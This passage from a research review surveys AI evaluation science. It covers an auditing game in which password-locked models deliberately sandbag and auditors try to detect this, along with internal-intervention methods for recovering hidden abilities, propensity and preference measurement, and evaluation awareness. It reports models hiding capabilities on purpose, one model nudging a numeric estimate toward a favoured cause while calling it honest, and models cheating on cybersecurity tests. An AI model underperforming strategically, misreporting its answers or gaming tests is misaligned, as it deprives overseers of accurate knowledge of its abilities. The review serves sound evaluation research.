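In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, the blue team judged only Oak correctly. It was suspicious of every benign model and reported that Cedar was the only one that should be deployed. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, since the rules rewarded confidence.)

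Cedar escaped detection because its mistakes looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. The red team had trained it to match both a smaller Llama model's answers and the probabilities that model gave to every possible next token. In one test, Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. With the password, it correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones once and answered 8. The smaller model made the same kind of mistake and answered 6. Imitation of this quality was new, as *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, 2025) had reported only "mediocre success" in training a model to mimic a weaker one.

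The blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and changing prompts, and both misled it. In the transcripts, innocent failures looked deliberate. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspiciously close to half. Yew was functionally identical to the trusted model the team used for comparison. The team still found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because it had expected the models under test to be more capable than the trusted one.

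Changing the prompt worked no better. The team tested worked examples and 16 system prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, should not have helped a benign model. Benign models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and Yew improved more than Cedar.

The best evidence in this phase came from probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team did not trust them enough to overrule the other evidence.

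### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could train each model on correct answers written by a stronger model. It used one demonstration per test. This raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with its password, and the team correctly changed its verdict on Cedar. The team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises or training Yew at all, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five. Later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed Oak's hidden ability.

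Benign models also improved, so improvement alone doesn't show that a model was hiding an ability. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science test by ten points, and the trusted model gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, training raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, but these scores aren't evidence of a hidden ability, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves it had been shown.

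An evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can perform doesn't need to know why its first score was low. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train the model on a few correct answers to the test itself, which removes any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. Detection still matters because it is alarming if a model has been concealing its abilities, and developers can't tell that from a better score alone.

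Training on something other than the test itself was much less reliable. A demonstration from the science test raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on almost every test. Oak underperformed only on hacking, and demonstrations from other tests did not improve its hacking score. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one ability often unlocked others, even ones behind different passwords. Whether recovering one ability also recovers others therefore seems to depend on how the model came to hide them.

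The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no sandbagging model improved. This supports Clymer's view that helpful-only training is not enough to rule out underperformance. Earlier experiments had more success with this kind of training, possibly because their requests were closer to the tests.

The game does not provide an error rate for sandbagging detection. The blue team flagged all three benign models in the first phase, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, and the red team had designed two of the three to cause false alarms. Only one blue team took part, and both sandbagging models in the final came from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues tried several other techniques after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

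### Opening the lock from inside

Fine-tuning requires correct answers, which may not exist for a difficult research task, and it changes the model. Several papers from 2026 try to recover hidden abilities by intervening in the model's internal workings instead.

Le and colleagues recorded the internal signals of password-locked models with and without the password, and found the direction in which the two sets of signals differed on average. Their method, reference-grafting, sets the signal along that direction to its unlocked value in a few layers of the model. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to the signal instead, which may not move it far enough. Le and colleagues found that accuracy stays low until the signal crosses a threshold.

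Eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions in school science. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning and at most 3% for adding random noise to the weights. On programming tasks, grafting recovered 92% or more in three models specialised for code but only 39% in a general-purpose model.

This comparison favours grafting because the researchers used the password, which an auditor would not have, to find the unlocked value. Without the password, the method recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. An auditor also cannot rely on telling the model to sandbag and measuring the difference, because the direction found that way recovered almost nothing from a lock that had been trained into the model. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is obtaining a trustworthy example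 of honest behaviour.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), by the same three researchers, explains why a graft works in some layers but not others. It compares a model's layers to the rows of an exam sheet. In this comparison, early layers write "sandbag" on a note in the margin, and a later layer reads the note and commits to an answer. Erasing the note helps only after the early layers have finished writing it and before the later layer reads it.

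The experiments used 48 sandbagging models, built from three base models using prompts, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit-breaking. Excluding the circuit-broken models, a graft in a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. The layer where the "writing" was strongest also predicted where the graft would work best (correlation 0.84), which supports the proposed explanation. In circuit-broken models, many layers write and commit at once, and the median recovery was 2%.

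Tan and colleagues then replayed the model's stored record of having read the password. This fully recovered the hidden abilities, even in circuit-broken models, but that result was guaranteed because replaying the record is mathematically equivalent to giving the model the password. More usefully, a wrong password in the same format worked just as well, so an auditor who could guess the format might not need the password itself.

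In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text. They treated two heads as connected if their activity varied together across questions. In all four models, which had 20 to 70 billion parameters, heads had fewer connections within their own group when the model was sandbagging. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered some of the hidden performance, more than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average.

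Training small adjustments to those heads worked better. One model, Mistral-24B, scored about 24% on a broad multiple-choice exam when prompted to underperform. Noise raised this to 33%, full fine-tuning to 68% and adjusting the heads to 71%. For password-locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads without using the password, which makes their method more realistic for an auditor than grafting.

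When good demonstrations are unavailable, another option is to combine weak ones with reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ryd and others that takes this approach, which follows naturally from Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that poor demonstrations alone are not enough.

### Whether fine-tuning can be relied on

Greenblatt, Taylor and Le and their colleagues all found that fine-tuning could recover most or all of a hidden ability. Niyigaba and colleagues got a very different result with password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*:

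| Method | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Adjusted attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |

Results from full fine-tuning of the base model also varied widely from run to run. But the last row suggests these locks were not especially strong. If five examples in a prompt can bring a model above 50%, the ability was easy to elicit, and the low scores for fine-tuning probably have more to do with how the researchers did the fine-tuning than with the locks.

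The number of demonstrations may be part of the explanation. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues wanted methods that work with very few and compared budgets as small as four. The choice of demonstrations may matter too. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from a general exam, whereas the Mistral models were released with questions about hazardous knowledge. If the fine-tuning and the test used different subjects, the result would resemble Oak's, where training on other tasks did not help. These are guesses, and the experiments so far do not show which is right.

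Results for circuit-broken models differ in the other direction. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap in the models Le and colleagues built. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned two models from *The Elicitation Game* and reached 58% accuracy with one and 29% with the other. The measures differ, but the results suggest that locks of the same type can vary greatly in strength.

The scoring method also affects the result. When Le and colleagues applied grafting to a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, it appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and grafting recovered only 35% of the gap.

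An evaluator should therefore not treat one failed fine-tuning attempt as evidence that a model lacks an ability. It makes sense to repeat the training with more demonstrations from the task, and to try putting a few examples in the prompt, which takes almost no effort.

### From planted locks to real systems

A password-locked model underperforms only because it was trained to. Taylor and colleagues think this may be easier to remove than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals. A model with such goals might perform well whenever it picked up signs that it was being trained, leaving training nothing to correct, and continue to underperform elsewhere.

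Real sandbagging may also be easier to find, because a model without a built-in rule may have to work out when to underperform and by how much. If it does this in writing, a monitor can read its reasoning. The red team's models never needed to reason about underperforming, so this kind of monitoring could not have worked in the game.

To get somewhat more natural behaviour, Le and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation, without showing them which wrong answers to give. Grafting still recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three models when the answer was a single letter. When the models wrote their answers out, in three of four runs every graft that left the writing fluent failed.

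A broader weakness of the evidence is that most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions, short programs or puzzles with a definite solution. A model that helps plan research can underperform by suggesting a dull experiment instead of a good one, and there is no answer key for judging such suggestions. Demonstrations are also scarcest for this kind of work.

Complete recovery is measured only against the ability the researchers planted. Oak's score on the hacking exercises rose by 13 points with its password and by about 35 after training on one demonstration. Either the training taught Oak something new, or the password did not unlock everything Oak could already do. Even the researchers who hid the ability cannot be sure which, so an auditor who recovers one hidden ability from an unfamiliar model can't conclude that there are no others.

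There is little evidence that models underperform without anyone planting the behaviour. Tice (2025) reports the most direct case in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Mistral Large 120B underperformed in one setting without instructions to do so, and adding random noise to its weights restored its full performance. This shows that a model can have an ability and fail to use it for reasons nobody intended, but one model in one setting is too little evidence to judge how common that is. Niyigaba and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Meinke and others in which models deliberately underperformed without explicit instructions, though in scenarios the researchers had set up.

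Models sometimes underperform without strategically hiding their abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who happened to write like such a user would underestimate the model.

Noise succeeded on Mistral Large but recovered almost nothing from the password-locked models that Le and colleagues tested. In the analysis after the auditing game, the best noise setting improved scores by an average of 9% on tests where models sandbagged and 4% where they did not, too small a difference to identify the sandbagging models. Yet it roughly doubled the scores of models prompted to underperform. A method's results on planted locks, good or bad, may therefore not carry over to underperformance that arises in some other way.

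Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetected unless trained to, but they do not give strong assurance of this. For now, the experiments are better evidence about evaluators' methods than about how often real models hide their abilities.

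## Predicting actions from measured abilities and preferences

A company that wants a system to answer customers' letters cannot test it on next year's letters. Even if evaluators have found every ability the model has, someone still has to predict how the system will do on new tasks. One approach is to measure the system and the task on a common scale and convert the two measurements into a probability of success. The oldest formulas use only ability. Researchers have recently added propensities, which improve the predictions a little. A model's stated preferences predict what it will recommend much better than how well it will perform.

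### The ability curve

Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, often gives the probability that a test-taker succeeds at a task as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a determines how sharply success depends on the gap between them. With a = 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit below. With a = 3, the last two figures become 95% and 5%.

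METR's time horizons come from the same curve, with θ as the logarithm of the 50% time horizon, b as the logarithm of the task's length, and a as the slope β.

The formula needs a difficulty for every task, which is hard to get for new ones. Exam designers usually estimate difficulty from many test-takers' results, so the estimate depends on who took the exam, and this method gives no estimate for a task nobody has tried. METR's measure has a similar limit, since someone has to time a person doing the task or estimate how long it would take. Task length is also a single number, so it can't distinguish between two hour-long tasks that require very different skills.

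### Ability profiles

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the difficulty of a task from its text alone, using 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it contains. A language model applies a written rubric for each scale, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's.

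One example is a well-known puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might rate 4 on understanding other minds but 0 on quantitative reasoning.

The researchers rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales and gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand and derived an ability score from the curve. A model's 18 scores form its ability profile. In a simplified example with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its high third ability doesn't compensate.

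A profile is more useful than an average score for predicting actions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that average does not show how much its chances differ between the easiest question and the hardest. A profile can also settle some arguments about what models "can" do. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which describes a study published in *Nature*, attributes contradictory claims about whether AI can reason to tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities.

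The scale for the amount of work corrects for tasks that are hard only because they combine many easy ones. Suppose a system gets 95% of simple additions right and its errors are independent. If passing an exercise requires getting all ten of its additions right, the system passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Someone who looked only at that pass rate would underestimate the system's ability to add.

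Zhou and colleagues train an "assessor", a statistical model that predicts from a task's demand levels whether a particular AI system will succeed. They note that earlier assessors typically did poorly outside the tasks they were trained on. Theirs did better than assessors based on the question's text, by the widest margin on new tasks and new benchmarks.

An assessor can do better than the alternatives and still be wrong fairly often. A common measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that an assessor scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When other researchers used the same 18 demand levels to predict how ten models would answer 360 reading questions, the average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69. The assessors ranked a success above a failure only about two times in three, even though they had learned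 from other questions in the same set. This was a hard test, because half of the questions had no answer in the text and the researchers had prompted some of the models to be unusually bold or timid.

A company could have a language model rate its customers' letters, then compare the ratings with the profiles of several AI systems to decide which letters to keep for its staff. But the published profiles come from benchmark questions, and Zhou and colleagues leave interactive evaluation to others. A profile also doesn't show whether a deployed system has the tools it needs or will attempt the work.

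### When a tendency can be too strong or too weak

More ability should never make a system worse at a task, but a stronger tendency, such as caution or risk-taking, can. In the gambling item described earlier, a very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on a small chance of $500, so neither chooses the option with the highest expected value.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extend the ability curve to such cases in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They give each task a band of suitable propensities, with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and multiply two logistic curves:

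P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b₁)) × σ(a′(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity. The first curve lowers the probability when θ is too low, and the second lowers it when θ is too high.

Without the adjustments A and a′, the formula would penalise narrow bands unfairly. If both were set to 1, a system in the middle of a band from −3 to 1 would succeed only 78% of the time, and one in the middle of a band from 0 to 1 only 39%. But a narrow band should mean that few systems are suited to the task, not that a suited system often fails. For example, a system might have to pick the pot with more money when a red pot holds $100. Even a slight preference for red causes a mistake if the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong preference does if it holds $200. A system with no preference for red should choose correctly in both cases.

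The researchers therefore make the sides of the curve steeper when the band is narrow, and then scale the whole curve so that its peak is exactly 1. If r is half the width of the band,

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

They give the gambling item a band from −3 to 1, where positive numbers mean an aversion to risk. With a = 1, r is 2, a′ is e^0.5 or about 1.65, and A is about 1.075. At θ = 2, the first curve is almost exactly 1 and the second is σ(−1.65), or about 0.16, so the probability of success is 1.075 × 0.16, or about 0.17. Other values follow in the same way:

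| Propensity θ | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The probability is close to one half at the limits of the band, as it is on the ability curve when ability equals difficulty. If a task has no upper limit, the second curve is always 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve, so an ability is mathematically a tendency for which having more never lowers the probability.

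A peak of 1 also means that the formula allows for no cause of failure except an unsuitable propensity. Anyone who applied it to difficult tasks would mistake a lack of skill for an unsuitable propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore measured propensities with questions they wrote to be easy enough that ability should hardly matter.

### What propensities add to a prediction

The researchers measured four propensities: a preference for red or blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to give answers about things one doesn't know. They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity and tested 12 models, ten from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families and two from OpenAI. Each model answered without a system prompt and with seven different system prompts, which told it to be anything from extremely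 biased in one direction to extremely biased in the other. For each model and prompt, the researchers chose the value of θ that makes the model's answers most probable.

The measured bias usually correlated strongly with the bias specified in the prompt, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the main exception, with a correlation of 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for a Nemotron model.

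This is good evidence that the method can detect a tendency. It is weaker evidence about the tendencies models have without such prompts, because a model that prefers red after being told to may be following instructions. Some models did show strong tendencies with no system prompt. For example, Llama 3.2 had a risk score of −2.79, near the reckless end of the scale.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used the 360 reading questions mentioned above to test whether propensities improve predictions. When the assessor also used information on how much each question tested the tendency to answer without knowing, its average AUROC rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70.

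They then tried six benchmarks not designed to test propensities, including law-school and civil-service exams. When the assessor had already learned from questions in the same benchmarks, adding propensities raised the AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On a benchmark it had not seen, predictions improved for ten of the 12 models and the gain was 0.019, which means the assessor ranked about two more pairs in 100 correctly.

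The gain is real but small, and the experiment does not directly test the two-sided curve, because the researchers gave the assessor the propensity each question calls for but not each model's measured θ. The result therefore suggests that knowing which tasks are hurt by caution or overconfidence improves prediction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when systems act over long periods or deal with people, but they have not tested this.

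*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in October, provides a larger set of materials, with rubrics and 8,376 questions for 28 propensities, including impatience, need for power and conformity. GPT-4o wrote each question for a particular band of levels. GPT-5.1 then judged the band from the finished question without seeing the intended one. The judged band matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both its limits were within one level of the intended limits for 83.2%.

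An error of one level can change a prediction substantially. If the upper limit in the gambling example were 2 instead of 1, the predicted success rate at θ = 2 would be 0.52 instead of 0.17. Such errors may partly cancel out over hundreds of questions, but a prediction for a single task could be far off. Romero and colleagues also point out that language models wrote the questions and rated them using the same rubrics, so agreement between the two steps shows consistency rather than accuracy. The researchers have not yet used the battery to measure any system.

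### Which behaviour follows a stated preference

Evaluators can learn about a model's preferences more directly by asking. They usually present two outcomes, ask which the model prefers, and build a ranking from many such answers. The ranking helps predict behaviour only if the model acts in line with it when nobody is asking about preferences.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether preferences predict behavior in five leading models, which they do not name. They asked each model to compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately to rank 36 of them in a single answer. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. They then looked for the same preferences in new conversations, without telling the models to act on them.

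The models' advice closely followed their own preferences. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the correlation between a model's recommendations and its own preferences was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, it was between 0.80 and 0.91. The first result is less surprising than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I choose?" are similar questions. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

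The models' refusals also correlated with their preferences. The researchers repeated each request until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. When refusing, three models cited a need to remain neutral more often for recipients they disliked, and called the choice a personal decision more often for recipients they liked. A developer who reads only the stated reason for a refusal could therefore miss the preference behind it.

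Preferences affected performance much less. Models answered yes-or-no reading questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The model with the strongest effect answered 88.9% of questions correctly for the recipients it liked least and 89.5% for those it liked most.

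Slama and colleagues found no effect of preferences on tasks that required tools, but these tests could have missed one. Each model attempted 16 hacking exercises and 53 general tasks, five times for each of its five favourite and five least favourite recipients. Even if the runs were independent, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups could be as large as seven percentage points on the hacking exercises and four on the general tasks. The tests could not have detected an effect of half a point, like the one on the reading questions.

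Reading-comprehension questions and hacking exercises give a model little room to do slightly better work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied writing instead in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first measured seven models' preferences among religions, animal species, countries and policies. The preferences were coherent, and a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices.

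Next they asked the models for essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, as entries in a competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Sometimes this was an outcome the model ranked highly, and sometimes one it ranked low. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The researchers made similar comparisons for other changes to the prompt:

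| First entry | Second entry | Comparisons won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Prompt urges the model to try hard | No such urging | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Written for a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

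Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference for any combination of model and type of writing. The second row shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. It also shows that a plain request doesn't get a model's best work, so an evaluator estimating the limit of a model's ability should at least ask it to try hard.

In the last row, however, the models did worse work for harmful causes. They had agreed to do it, since Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before comparing the entries. For grant proposals, the entry for a harmful cause won only 29.9% of comparisons. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these causes, unlike the outcomes in the first row. An aversion that comes from safety training may therefore lower the quality of a model's work even though its other preferences do not. An evaluator who tests a dangerous ability with openly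 harmful requests could underestimate it, even if the model never refuses.

### Preferences that affect the answer itself

Preferences have more influence when the content of an answer can favour one outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user wanted the most accurate estimate but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that benefited the good cause.

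In one example, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model first estimated 54 million, then 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, and stated several times that it was giving its honest estimate. A Qwen model in the same experiment openly wrote that it should aim for the good cause.

In another experiment, closer to the studies of stated preferences, the researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to choose one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to choose the activity they preferred, even when they had a tool that could choose randomly.

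Betley and colleagues caution that many of these biases are small and some of the tasks are artificial. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of developers. A model that shows no bias may have no preference between the outcomes, rather than being better at setting its preferences aside.

These experiments suggest that preferences are more likely to affect which answer a model gives than how well it performs a task. The accounts assistant from earlier might favour certain suppliers when asked to recommend one, but still pay every supplier's invoices with the same accuracy. The main evidence against this is an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. But deciding whether to persist with a transfer is partly a choice about who should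 get the money.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they reveal through their choices. The difference matters for AI systems because asking a model about its values takes minutes, while observing enough of its real choices may take months.

How well a model's stated preferences match its revealed preferences depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed rankings of 16 values in 24 models. The stated rankings came from asking which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, was more important. The revealed rankings came from 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which each possible action favoured different values.

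When the models had to pick a side in both tests, agreement between the tests varied widely. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and ignored those answers. The remaining answers presumably reflected stronger preferences. But when models could also decline to take sides in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they rarely took sides and so left little to rank.

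A forced choice can make a weak preference look like a firm one. It is still a fair test for a system that must approve or reject every application in deployment. If a system can instead pass difficult cases to a person, a test that includes that option represents its work better.

Evaluators can also infer a model's preferences from its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would do, then find the costs of different errors that would best explain its decisions. Suppose a model gives an invoice a 20% chance of being fraudulent and holds it back anyway. If it is minimising expected cost, it must treat paying a fraudulent invoice as at least four times as bad as delaying a genuine one, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Asking for the probability separates the model's beliefs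 from its preferences. A log of held invoices can't do this, because a model that thought every invoice was probably fraudulent would produce the same log.

Preferences inferred in one setting may still fail to predict choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' choices in games with predictions based on the models' answers to questions about their preferences. The comparison uses only the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot explain the differences. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself. Errors about the partner's earnings and the environment varied with the game and the model.

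### Whether a preference can make an action unavailable

Someone who thinks that a settled refusal removes an ability could argue that a strong enough preference does the same. In a deployment, this would require the preference to hold under every prompt the system might receive. The preferences in these studies were stable when researchers asked about them in similar ways, but many changed when the prompt changed.

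On the two-sided curve, a risk-averse system at θ = 2 has a 17% chance of choosing the best gamble. If a customer's system prompt moves it to θ = 0, the chance rises to 90% without any retraining. Prompts of this kind moved most of the models that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested. The 17% is a fair prediction for customers who leave the prompt alone, but it isn't evidence that customers who can change the prompt couldn't get the system to choose the best gamble.

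Other experiments found preferences that were easy to shift. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), researchers in the US Federal Reserve System, had models divide money between themselves and others. Most models favoured equal shares, more strongly than people do in similar experiments. But the models' choices changed when the researchers hid the social context or altered the models' internal signals.

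However, models do not always follow instructions about values. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of 16 values in its system prompt, its choices often matched the ranking less well than they had without it. An older study, *Right vs. Right* (2024), tested whether examples of the opposite preference would reverse models' choices in ethical dilemmas. The best model reversed its choice in only 44.1% of cases. Prompts can therefore fail to impose a preference, but a determined user may still be able to obtain one particular action, which is usually an easier goal.

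In the AISI study, one model gave no usable answer to 37% of the donation questions, even after 100 attempts. A model with a 1% chance of answering on each independent attempt would also leave about 37% of questions unanswered, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so this result doesn't show that the model would always refuse those questions. When the researchers wrote the first words of the answer so that the model began by agreeing, it gave usable answers more than 90% of the time.

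Whether that model "can" give donation advice therefore depends on who is using it. A programmer who can write the start of the model's answer can get the advice almost every time. A customer using an ordinary chat window usually cannot do this, and may give up long before the model has refused a hundred times.

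## Tests that imitate deployment

Evaluators use ability scores and stated preferences from one setting to predict how a system will behave in another. They can make the two settings more similar by imitating deployment conditions in the test. Psychologists call the resemblance between a test and everyday conditions ecological validity. No imitation is exact, so evaluators have to know which differences could change the result.

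### What has to match

A test of the accounts assistant could differ from real use in at least six ways:

| What should match | A poor test of the assistant | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every invoice is typed and complete | Suppliers also send blurred photographs and duplicate bills |
| Tools and permissions | The payment tool works without a manager's code | The tool rejects payments without the code |
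| Length of task | Each test is a single invoice | The assistant works through a month's invoices in one session |
| Consequences | The money is pretend and nobody replies | Real money leaves the account, and suppliers and clerks respond |
| Standard of success | Software checks only the amount | The auditor also checks the supplier and the date |
| The model's belief about whether the situation is real | The supplier is called "Test Company Ltd" | Nothing suggests a test |

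These mismatches can bias a result in either direction. Tidy invoices make the assistant look better than it is, while a test without clerks to correct it may make it look worse. Evaluators also introduce some mismatches on purpose. A safety assessor may switch off a filter to see what the model would do without it, but the result then applies to a deployment without the filter.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

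Evaluators usually count a programming task as done if the code passes automatic tests. A software project's maintainers also want readable code that doesn't break anything else. METR compared the two standards on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real problems reported in open-source software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

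That estimate allows for inconsistency among the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% scored 50%. The models' adjusted success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their rates under the automatic tests; without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. A manager who wants to know how many fixes her maintainers will accept should use the unadjusted figures, because her maintainers may be just as strict.

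Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to help. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may also do better.

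Automatic tests can also reject acceptable solutions. OpenAI points out that this can happen with tests taken from real projects, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 tasks it checked, but those tasks came from a benchmark that people had already screened for unfair tests.

A standard of success must also specify how to count cheating, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested on cybersecurity tried to cheat at least sometimes.

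### Measuring evaluation awareness

An evaluator can compare a test's inputs and tools with real ones, but cannot look up what a model believes about its situation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, used three indirect measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2:

- *Detection.* A separate copy of the model reads the whole record and says whether it comes from real use or a test.
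- *Verbalised awareness.* Another model searches GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it is in an alignment test.
- *Metagaming.* Another model searches the reasoning for thoughts about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

The researchers applied these measures to real conversations, several kinds of test, and "simulated deployment", in which the model writes new replies to real users' messages.

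| Material | Detected as a test | Verbalised awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

When asked directly, GPT-5.2 recognised almost every traditional test. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

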